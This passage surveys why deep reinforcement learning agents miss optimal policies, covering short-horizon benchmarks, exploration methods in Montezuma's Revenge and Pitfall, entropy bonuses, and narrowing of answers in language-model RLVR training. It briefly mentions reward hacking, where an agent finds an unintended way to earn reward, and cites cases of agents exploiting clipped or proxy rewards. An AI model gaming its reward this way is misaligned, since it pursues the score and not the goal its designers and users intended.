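All three algorithms are optimal when episodes last 20 steps, but at 200 steps PPO and DQN reach less than a quarter of the best score. GORP, which had twenty times as much experience as the other two, reached the optimum at 50 steps but scored less than half of it at 100. Its run with 5 million training steps scored 4 at 100 steps, so more experience clearly helps, but the scores do not suggest that the error will soon disappear. One could still object that nobody has trained PPO or DQN on these environments for much longer or with much larger networks.

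The strict definition of success accounts for some of the failures. PPO covered more than 95% of the distance to the optimum in the longest version of Freeway, where it scored 24 out of 25, and in the 50-step version of Atlantis. In nine other environments, its final return equals the optimum, but the list of outcomes counts it as having failed. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain this mismatch. It may come from a difference between a typical seed and the best result, or from rounding, as in the two Chaser levels, where returns are fractions below 1. If all eleven counted as successes, PPO's total would rise from 95 to 106, but almost a third of the environments would remain unsolved.

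The mismatch also goes the other way. In at least four gridworlds, PPO counts as successful but has a final return of 0, possibly because the rule accepts success during training. PPO samples its actions at random during training, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests it always took the most probable action. They noticed that some agents reached the optimum in most training episodes but never in a test. If the most probable action is wrong in a single state, a deterministic agent can fail every time, whereas an agent that samples its actions can get past that state by luck.

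### What BRIDGE leaves out

BRIDGE is biased towards environments small enough to tabulate, and its episodes are short. A ten-step Atari episode at two actions per second lasts five seconds. The Breakout results suggest that longer episodes would produce more failures, although other games could behave differently. Two actions per second is also unusually slow. Pong may be harder for an agent that acts every half second than for one that acts fifteen times a second, so PPO's score of −1 in the 100-step version, where the optimum is 4, is not evidence about Pong as researchers normally train it.

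Training also ended as soon as a run met the criterion, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that reached the optimum would have stayed there with more training. The median of five seeds hides how much the runs differ.

The lack of chance events is the most serious restriction. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding sticky actions to all 155 environments in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. At each step, the environment has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A fixed sequence of actions no longer works, so the agent needs a policy that responds to its current state.

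They also relaxed the criterion, counting an environment as approximately solvable if always choosing the action with the highest expected return under subsequent random play got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the optimal one. More than half of the environments met this standard, and many more did after two to five steps of planning. PPO was again most likely to succeed in the environments that needed the least planning. These shares are not directly comparable with the 104 of 155 in the deterministic version, where the policy had to be exactly optimal.

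GORP cannot run in these environments because replaying the same actions no longer leads to the same state. Its replacement, SQIRL, collects episodes in which the agent follows its learned policy up to some step and then acts at random. It trains a neural network on these episodes to predict the random policy's return. SQIRL then improves the prediction by working backwards through a few steps, assuming at each one that the agent takes the best next action instead of a random one. It uses the result to learn the policy for the step where the random actions began, then moves on to the next step.

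The definition of the effective horizon changes accordingly. If Δₖ is the smallest difference, over all states, between the best action and the next best after k steps of planning, then

H̄ = min over k of [ k + log_A(1/Δₖ²) ]

If the difference between two actions is half as large, the learner needs about four times as many episodes to tell them apart, which explains what happened in the corridor.

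Across more than 150 of these environments, SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of those where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. So in most environments that the two standard algorithms solve, random exploration and a few steps of planning are enough, even when the environment includes chance events and the agent uses a neural network. The result supports the shortfall view, since it links failure to a property of the environment that researchers can define without training PPO or DQN. But the sticky-action environments are copies of the same short games, and the 15% that SQIRL missed show that PPO and DQN can succeed in ways the theory doesn't explain.

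### Continuous control: the linear quadratic regulator

All the environments so far offer a short list of actions. A robot controller instead has to choose quantities, such as the force of a motor, and its states and actions can't all be listed in a table. The linear quadratic regulator is an important problem of this kind in control theory that has an exact solution. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise, and the controller tries to minimize a sum of squares that penalizes straying from the target and using a lot of force.

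In a one-dimensional example without noise, the state x is the distance from the target, the control u changes it to x + u, and each step has a cost of x² + u². The optimal rule is u = −0.618x, which has a total cost of 1.618 starting from x = 1. The cost of any other rule of this form can also be calculated. The rule u = −0.5x has a cost of 1.667, or 3% more than the optimum, and u = −x, which reaches the target in one step, has a cost of 2, or 24% more. With many state variables, the coefficient becomes a matrix, which can be computed from a standard equation if the dynamics are known.

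An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can estimate them from data and calculate from the estimate, which is the model-based approach, or learn without estimating them, as model-free methods like DQN and PPO do. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) compares the two approaches on estimating the value of a fixed controller, which many model-free methods have to do repeatedly to improve a controller. Once the amount of data is large, the model-based method always needs less data than least-squares temporal difference learning, a classic model-free method. The factor can be at least as large as the number of state variables, so with 20 variables the model-free method may need 20 times as much data for the same accuracy.

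Lower bounds in the same paper show that no method could do much better than the model-based one on the family of problems it studies. The model-free method eventually reaches the right answer, so its gap at any fixed budget comes from learning more slowly. Neither method uses a neural network, and the result gives no success rate for PPO or DQN in continuous control. It does identify one source of error that BRIDGE cannot isolate, because a model-free agent may still be far from the optimum with data that would be plenty for an agent that learned the dynamics.

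## Rewards that agents never find: hard-exploration games

PPO did no better than random play in 18 of its 60 failures on the tabulated environments, usually because the only reward lay at the end of a long sequence of moves. Full-length Atari games have the same problem on a larger scale, and Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye became the standard tests for it.

### Three games with distant rewards

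In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer searches an underground pyramid. The first room has two locked doors and a key on a ledge at the far left. To get the key, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, run left past a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump. The explorer earns no points before getting the key, and loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

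In Montezuma's Revenge, random key presses mostly cancel each other out or kill the player's character. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. At the usual fifteen actions a second, that is about nine hours of play.

Pitfall has 32 treasures scattered over 255 jungle scenes, and obstacles such as rolling logs take points away. Random play therefore loses points, with an average score of −265. Agents learn to stand still or pace about near the start, which earns 0. The treasures are worth 112,000 points in total, so the best possible return is known. (The human record is 114,000 because the game starts the player with 2,000 points.)

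In Private Eye, the player drives a detective's car around a city. The large rewards come from finding evidence and stolen goods and returning them to the right places. An average human scores 69,571, while PPO scores 105.

### Paying agents for novelty

In 2015 DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or 50 million actions. In that many actions, a random player would reach the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* about a hundred times. Yet DQN and similar early agents didn't reliably find a way out of the first room, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), so they almost never reached the rewards beyond the key. Later agents without special exploration methods levelled off at about 2,500 points, even with up to 22 billion frames, according to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019).

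An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small environment, a program can count its visits to each state and pay a bonus of, say, 1/√N on the Nth visit. In an Atari game, almost every screen is new in some detail, so nearly all the counts would be 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, which comes from a model that estimates how probable each screen is. Let ρ be the model's probability for a screen before it trains on that screen, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with N visits to this screen out of n in total, then

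ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1),

and solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 1%. If seeing the screen once more raises this to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus is a tenth as large. Seeing one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a screen that the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count.

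DQN with this bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and once scored 6,600. Burda and colleagues report that it averaged 3,700 in that game and scored 15,806 in Private Eye. Every method they list for Pitfall scored 0 or less.

Burda and colleagues' own method, random network distillation (RND), needs no probability model. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The agent's bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. Earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, which can trap an agent wherever the future is random. When Burda and colleagues tested such a bonus, the agent went back and forth between two rooms. The environment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so the agent could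 never predict which room it would end up in.

RND was trained on about 2 billion frames per game with these sticky actions, without human demonstrations or information from inside the emulator. It averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, more than the average human's 4,753, and its best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. An agent trained only on the bonus, not the score, still reached 6,700 points in its best episodes. But RND scored −3 in Pitfall, and it scored 8,666 in Private Eye, less than the pseudo-count agent.

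The missing rooms of the first level are behind two doors in a row. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To pass the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up their points. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for new rooms was too small for the agent to learn to save its keys, so it got through only by accident. They conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as trying out an unfamiliar object, but not plans that require giving something up now for a much later gain.

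### Forgetting a frontier and failing to return to it

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested two more general reasons why agents with exploration bonuses stall. They call the first detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, using up the bonus there, then happens to enter the eastern maze, where the bonus is still fresh, and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze is still valuable, but nothing in the agent's current experience leads it back, because the path there no longer gives a bonus and the network has probably forgotten the way.

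They call the second problem derailment. An agent usually explores by mixing random actions into what it has already learned, and these can keep it from reaching the place where exploration would be useful. Suppose the way to a promising room takes 200 correct actions in a row and the agent makes a random mistake 5% of the time. It will arrive about once in 28,500 attempts, though it would arrive every time without the random actions.

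Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping an archive of places and separating the return from the exploration. Its first version shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness, and treats screens with the same picture as one place, called a cell. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
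2. Return to it by loading the saved state of the emulator.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the movement has a direction.
4. Save every new cell with its emulator state, its score and the actions that led there. If the new route to a known cell scores higher, or is shorter for the same score, replace the old one.

This phase involves no neural network. It produces a fixed list of actions that would fail if the game's timing changed slightly, so a second phase trains a network to play under sticky actions. The network starts near the end of a successful route and practises with PPO until it does at least as well as the route did from there. The starting point then moves back a little, and this repeats until the network can play from the beginning.

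The 2019 version averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall, it reached 22 rooms but found no treasure. The revised version, from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), adjusts how coarse the shrunken picture is as it goes. It scored in Pitfall and came close to the human record in Private Eye.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
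|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | 0 or less | 15,806 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, without saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 | not tested |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge and saved states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | not tested |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
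| Human record | 1,219,200 | 114,000 | 101,800 |

PPO and RND trained on about 2 billion frames. Each Go-Explore agent without game knowledge learned from ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each, then trained for 10 billion more. That total of 30 billion frames is almost 16 years of continuous play.

A robot experiment in the 2021 paper tests the diagnosis more directly. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus earned none in 2 billion frames, although it used the same description of the arm and the object as Go-Explore. This second agent learned to touch the object but not to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. Go-Explore solved the task in 99% of 200 runs. But because it loaded saved states, it also didn't have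 to learn how to return to them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the archive.

### What the agents borrowed

Go-Explore can load a saved state to resume from any earlier moment without playing up to it, which no player can do. Its exploration phase also runs the game without sticky actions, so the same moves always have the same result. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer to train and test under the same conditions because realistic tasks work that way. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most robots and game agents train in simulators, and that only the final policy has to handle randomness.

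Their 2019 paper also describes a case where this reply fails. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy highway and there is a bridge nearby. In a deterministic simulator, the search will eventually find a sequence of steps that misses every car, and will keep it over the bridge route because it is shorter. The second phase then has to teach the network a route that nobody could repeat reliably.

The last two rows for Go-Explore in the table also depend on game knowledge. The researchers wrote small programs that read the explorer's position and room from the screen and, for Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys. Cells then represent what matters for exploring these games. The trained network still receives only the screen as input, but it learns from routes that the search found using this hand-picked information. Adding game knowledge raised the score about fortyfold in Montezuma's Revenge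 and fifteenfold in Pitfall.

In another version, the agent had to reach each cell by playing, using a policy trained to do so, with sticky actions on throughout. It still scored about twenty times as much as the average human in Montezuma's Revenge and three times as much in Pitfall, so saved states are not essential to the approach. However, this version used game knowledge too, and the table has no result for an agent with neither saved states nor game knowledge.

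People can also supply the exploration directly. The method in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* starts training episodes from states in one recorded human game, so the agent doesn't have to discover the route. Go-Explore's second phase is a modified version of this method that uses routes found by its own search instead of a human recording.

*Agent57* (2020) introduced an agent that relies on neither saved states nor recorded games. One network represents a family of policies, from highly exploratory ones to ones that only collect known rewards, and a separate mechanism learns which to favour at each stage of training. Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the standard human reference on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Its final results took 90 billion frames per game, or 47 years of play. Ecoffet and colleagues object that its tests were easier, because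 the games were mostly deterministic and had no sticky actions. RND had already passed the average human in Montezuma's Revenge, so DeepMind (2020), which built Agent57, goes too far in saying that all earlier deep RL agents had consistently failed in that game as well as in Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing.

### Solved, but far from the record

Researchers often call an Atari game solved when an agent beats the average human score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average human score is 0.4% of the record. Go-Explore without game knowledge scored nine times the human average, more than the 34,900 points that one group of expert players averaged, but only 3.6% of the record. In Pitfall, it beat the average human with about 6% of the available points. The exception is Private Eye, where Go-Explore reached 94% of the record and four of its five runs reliably achieved the highest possible score.

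Go-Explore passed the record in Montezuma's Revenge when it was given game knowledge, but this doesn't establish that the agent is close to optimal. Ecoffet and colleagues stopped each game after 400,000 frames, a little under two hours, and when they removed the limit, one agent frequently scored over 40 million. The levels after the third are almost identical, so a good enough player could keep collecting points almost indefinitely. There is a best possible score under the time limit, but nobody has computed it.

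Pitfall has a known optimal score, and the best Go-Explore agents fell about 8% short of it. In 2019, Go-Explore's exploration phase, which used game knowledge, entered all 255 rooms but got stuck at about 70,000 points. The search had kept only one route to each cell, and none of those routes led to a higher score. Extra training in the second phase recovered some of the lost points.

Later researchers also replaced the human average with the record in the formula for normalized scores. *GDI* (2021) treats an average above 100% over all games as evidence of superhuman play, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) counts the games in which an agent reaches the record. The table applies the formula to the first twelve Atari games in alphabetical order, using the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected in 2019. The scores for Agent57 and MEME, a faster successor,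 come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022).

| Game | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 100% | 33% |
| Amidar | 28% | 14% |
| Assault | 585% | 554% |
| Asterix | 76% | 77% |
| Asteroids | 1% | 3% |
| Atlantis | 14% | 16% |
| Bank Heist | 21% | 107% |
| Battle Zone | 108% | 97% |
| Beam Rider | 28% | 5% |
| Berzerk | 3% | 4% |
| Bowling | 78% | 86% |
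| Boxing | 100% | 100% |

Both agents beat the average human in all twelve games, and MEME had already done so after 200 million frames. But Agent57 beat the record in only three games, and MEME in two. MEME's average in Bank Heist is unreliable because its runs there varied widely. Agent57's mean over the twelve games is 95%, but most of that comes from Assault. Capping each score at 200%, as *GDI* does, lowers the mean to 63%. The median is 52%.

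The gaps in Atlantis, Asteroids, Bowling and River Raid come mainly from causes other than exploration. In Atlantis and Asteroids, a good agent can play almost indefinitely, so the time limit on a test game may account for most of the gap. Toromanoff and colleagues describe two further causes. Many agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and a perfect game of Bowling gives its 300 points as a single reward, so these agents earn more training reward by knocking the pins down one at a time. Such an agent may be close to optimal for the reward it trained on and still score poorly. In River Raid, shooting a fuel tank earns points, while collecting it earns none but lets the player keep going for longer. Human players recognize fuel as useful, but the agents shoot it and soon run out.

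### Optimal for the game the agent has seen

The Pitfall agent that stands still has a suboptimality gap of 112,000 points, which is all of the reward in the game. In all its episodes, it has lost points by moving and never earned any, so standing still would be the optimal policy if those episodes were the whole game. The agent has learned correctly from its data, but the data include no episode in which it collects a treasure.

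Theorems about optimal policies don't describe agents that never find the rewards. An optimal policy for Pitfall runs from treasure to treasure, but the trained agent doesn't find any. The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply either, because the agent never visits most of the game. One could apply the theorems to a smaller game containing only the states and rewards the agent has met, much as Turner and colleagues replaced the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. This gives the right prediction for Pitfall, but only to someone who already knows that the agent never found a treasure.

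An agent can fall short of optimal play even in that smaller game. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN would have reached the first key occasionally during training, yet it still failed to make reliable use of it. Failing to keep getting a reward is a different problem from never finding it.

Someone who holds the optimality view can reply that better exploration has repeatedly closed such gaps. The score in Montezuma's Revenge rose from about 2,500 to 3,700, then to 8,152 and 43,791, and then past the human record. In Pitfall, agents went from 0 to 92% of the optimum. Go-Explore's second phase trained ordinary networks that play from the screen under sticky actions. Networks could therefore represent good play all along, and the earlier agents lacked experience of the right parts of the game. On this view, never finding a reward is a temporary weakness of simple exploration methods, and stronger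 agents will have it less often.

The evidence supports this for individual games, but less so for a general solution. *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2021) compared 13 exploration methods on six small tasks, each with a single difficulty, such as a sparse or misleading reward. In almost 70,000 experiments, no method did well on all six. Zhao also cites a 2019 study by Taïga and colleagues, which found that the exploration bonuses that work best in Montezuma's Revenge often do worse than plain random exploration in easier Atari games. An agent trained with one of these bonuses may therefore find rewards that DQN misses in hard games, but miss some that DQN would collect in easier ones.

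The largest improvements also came after researchers knew what their agents were missing. They could see from human scores that Pitfall contained treasures, and could write down which features of the screen mattered. In an environment that no person has mastered, a score that stays at 0 could mean either that the agent has missed every reward or that there are none.

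## Settling too early on a worse policy

An agent can also fail to repeat something it has already done, as DQN did with the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tries to separate failures of exploration, where the agent never comes across good behaviour, from failures of optimization, where training doesn't turn good experience into a good policy.

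### Better episodes than the policy can repeat

Berseth compares the learned policy's average return with the best episodes the same agent produced during training. In an environment without chance events, "best" can mean the single highest-scoring episode, because replaying its actions gives the same score again. Elsewhere Berseth uses the average of the top 5% of all episodes, or of the top 5% of recent ones. For DQN, the recent episodes are the ones still in the memory from which it learns. To combine environments with different scales, Berseth divides the difference by the distance between the best episodes and a baseline policy:

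practical suboptimality = (best − policy) / (best − baseline), averaged over environments

A value of 0 means that the policy matches the agent's best episodes, and 1 means that it does no better than the baseline.

Berseth ran DQN and PPO with four seeds per experiment and found that the best episodes typically scored two to three times as much as the learned policy. The gap varied a lot between environments and was close to zero for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned policy scored near zero although the agent regularly produced much better episodes. On Atari-5, five games that stand in for the full Atari set, the practical suboptimality was about 0.68 for both algorithms, so each covered about a third of the distance to its own best play. The figure was similar for recent episodes, so the gap did not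 come only from a few lucky early games.

DQN scored higher than PPO on Atari-5, but PPO came closer to its own recent best. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN, which already produces good episodes that it can't exploit. Longer training did not close the gap between the agents' scores and their recent bests. Adding the novelty bonus RND raised the scores but widened the gap. Replacing DQN's usual three-layer network with an 18-layer one had the same two effects in two Atari games. On HalfCheetah, the gap appeared and grew as Berseth added layers to PPO's network.

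### How much of the gap is luck?

The best 5% of any varied set of episodes have a higher average return than the whole set, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose an optimal policy in a random environment has normally distributed returns with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. Its best 5% of episodes then average about 203. By Berseth's measure, this agent fails to exploit about half of its good experience, even though its policy cannot be improved.

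Random exploration has a similar effect. The agent that has learned the route through the ten-step corridor but takes a random action one time in ten earns 6.4 on average, while its best 5% of episodes all earn 10. With the coin-flipper as the baseline, its practical suboptimality is 0.40. Without the random actions, it would be zero.

Berseth checked both effects on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using versions without chance events. In these versions, a policy could exactly repeat the best single episode, so the optimal return is at least that high and any agent that scores lower is suboptimal. In Space Invaders, the trained agent still scored far below the best episode when it played without random actions. In Breakout, the agent without random actions came close to the top 5% of its episodes, so much of that gap was due to exploration noise.

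These checks show that luck and noise don't explain the whole effect, but not how much of the 0.68 on the full Atari games is real. One way to find out would be to freeze each trained policy, play many episodes with it, and compare the best 5% of those with the best 5% from training. The frozen policy's best episodes include the same kind of luck, so only the amount by which the best training episodes score higher would point to a failure of learning.

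The RND result is also ambiguous. An agent with a novelty bonus trains on the score plus the bonus, so it sometimes gives up points to see something new. Some of the wider gap may come from this change in reward.

### A confident policy stops testing the alternative

PPO and other policy-gradient methods explore by sampling actions from the policy they are training. As the policy assigns more probability to some actions, the agent tries the others less often and learns less about them.

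Take a slot machine with two arms, where one arm always pays 2 and the other 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is the softmax rule for two actions. Its expected return is

J = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

The policy gradient is the rate at which J rises as θ increases:

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p).

The gradient is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends. It is as small near p = 0, where the agent earns half of what it could, as it is near p = 1, where the agent is almost optimal. The table gives the number of updates the agent needs to return to p = 0.5 with a step size of 1.

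| Probability of the better arm | Gradient | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

Each tenfold drop in p, the probability of pulling the better arm, makes recovery take about ten times as long. The table's figures also assume the exact gradient, which always points towards the better arm. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from samples. At p = 1%, a batch of 64 pulls has a 53% chance of not including the better arm, and so of giving no evidence that its reward is higher. Sampling can also push the agent towards the worse arm if by chance it pulls that arm more often early in training.

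DQN is less prone to this because it keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate, however confident its estimates are. These actions let it retry a single alternative, but they rarely produce a long sequence of unusual moves, as seen in the hard-exploration games.

### The cheetah on its back

An agent can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, when the better behaviour is several changes away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward on its back. The reward is forward speed, so running upright would have earned more.

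Irpan guesses that the agent first found, through random movements, that falling forward was better than standing still. Once it fell forward consistently, it found that a sudden burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more reward. After that, every attempt began with the robot on its back, and learning to push itself along from there was easier than learning to get up and run. Each change raised the reward but took the robot further from the gait that would have earned the most.

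Another of Irpan's examples is Reacher, a two-part robot arm that has to move its tip to a target. In one failed run, the initial random weights tended to produce very large forces, so the arm began to spin. To stop the spinning, the agent would have had to take several exploratory actions in a row that slowed the arm, and it never did.

Irpan distinguishes these cases from reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn more than the designer expected. In these cases the strange behaviour earns less than the ordinary solution. He considers such poor local optima much more common than reward hacking. His account of the cheetah is a reconstruction from one run. If it is right, Berseth's measure would show almost no gap for the cheetah, because it would also be on its back in its best episodes. The same applies to the corridor agent that never reached the end, for which the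 measure also shows almost no gap.

### What an entropy bonus buys

The usual remedy for premature confidence is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. Entropy measures the spread of the policy's probabilities:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), summed over the actions a.

With two arms, the policy's entropy H is 0.69 when it chooses both equally often and 0.06 when it chooses one of them 1% of the time. The agent maximizes the reward plus τH, where the weight τ sets how strongly randomness is rewarded.

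At p = 1% on the slot machine, a bonus with τ = 0.5 makes the gradient towards the better arm 3.3 times as large. But the policy that maximises reward plus bonus then chooses the better arm only 88% of the time, so it earns 1.88 instead of 2. With τ = 0.1, the agent loses almost nothing at the end, but the gradient at p = 1% is only about 1.5 times as large. Researchers therefore often start with a large bonus and reduce it during training.

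Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this on a 5×5 grid with a reward in each of two corners, one larger than the other. The agent started in the top left corner, and the program computed the exact gradient, so sampling noise played no part. About 25% of the random starting policies still ended up going to the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus that decayed during training, none did. (They counted a policy as optimal if it beat the one that always goes to the smaller reward, which is a lenient test.)

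They then examined how the return changes around the two final policies. The worse policy lay in a flat region where small random changes to its parameters brought no improvement, and even worse policies lay between it and the better one. With the entropy bonus, many such changes brought an improvement. Because this agent had no need to explore, the bonus must have helped by changing the objective that the algorithm was maximizing, and not by encouraging exploration, which is the common explanation for why entropy bonuses work.

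The effect was less consistent on simulated robots. In Hopper and Walker, policies trained with large random variation in their actions reached 2 to 8 times the final reward of those trained with small variation, even though Ahmed and colleagues tested them all without randomness. On HalfCheetah, the final rewards were similar at every level of variation. The researchers could not identify in advance which environments would benefit, so an entropy bonus needs tuning and may not prevent training from settling on a worse policy.

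### When learning one skill stalls another

A network that has to learn several skills at once can spend long periods learning only one. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces this to two conditions that must both hold. The skills share parameters, so that improving one makes another worse, and the agent learns from its own behaviour, so that a skill it performs badly produces little useful data.

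Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, and the agent earns 1 for the action that matches the situation. J₁ and J₂ are its success rates in the two situations. The policy has separate parameters for each situation, plus a shared preference for one action over the other. If the algorithm follows the exact policy gradient, the success rates change at the speeds

J₁ changes at speed 2a² − ab and J₂ changes at speed 2b² − ab, where a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂).

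The product ab is how much sharing reduces the speed of learning. Suppose the agent succeeds half of the time in the first situation and 10% of the time in the second. Then a = 0.25 and b = 0.09, so J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.006. The agent gets worse at the second skill until it has nearly mastered the first. By then J₂ and b are both even smaller, so learning the second skill begins with a long plateau.

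When agents start with low success rates, more than half begin in a region where one of two skills improves only at the other's expense. In Schaul and colleagues' simulations, about 20% of runs passed through a plateau where progress slowed by a factor of at least 100,000. With eight skills, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Agents had few plateaus when either condition was removed, whether by giving them separate networks for the skills or by having them learn from uniformly random actions. Supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, produced no plateaus despite the same interference. The agent doesn't have to find the right action before it can learn from it, so the learning signal for a skill is strongest when the success rate is low.

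The plateaus in this example are not permanent, since the only stable endpoint is the one where both skills are perfect. But if an experiment with a fixed budget stopped during a plateau, the agent would appear to have settled. Schaul and colleagues suspect that this happens in Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts could interfere with one another. They did not test this, and they note that many deep RL agents learn without visible plateaus. Averaging over runs can hide plateaus that occur at different times. Plasticity loss, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn, could also produce similar-looking curves.

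### Language models and the narrowing of answers

Many language models are now trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer to a problem, and a program gives the answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the language model, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

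Training of this kind can sharply reduce the policy's entropy, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no reinforcement learning, with a version they trained with GRPO. Across 16 answers to a problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model averaged 3.2. The trained model nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem".

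As on the slot machine, training corrects a wrong answer less when the model is more confident in it. It lowers the probability of each token in the answer, but according to *AGPO* (2026), this penalty is multiplied by 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave the token. A wrong token with a probability of 99% therefore receives a penalty one-fiftieth as large as one with a probability of 50%.

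A model that always gives the same correct answer is optimal, so a lack of variety does not by itself lower the reward. The dispute is over problems that the model solved occasionally before training and never solves afterwards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for these problems by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

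Here is an invented example with two problems:

| Model | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The expected reward is pass@1, so training has brought the model much closer to the optimum. But the model can no longer solve problem B, and further training on B can't help because the model never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

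Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models caught up and overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. (For programming and visual reasoning, the comparison was with a model that already had other fine-tuning.)

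With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held for programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

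They also measure the trained model's pass@1 against the base model's pass@256, much as Berseth measures an agent against its best episodes. All six training algorithms they compared fell far short of this standard. Like Berseth's, it is demanding, because a problem counts as solved if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

### Does training add anything new?

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and adds no new kinds of reasoning. Later work supports part of this and disputes the rest.

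*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both in the kind of mathematics used for training and on a separate benchmark. A larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in its first few attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, failing all 256 attempts is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

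*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) links the losses to the base model's most common answer. Training helps when that answer is correct and does harm when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a wrong one more often. This would explain why the same algorithm can widen a model's range on some problems and narrow it on others.

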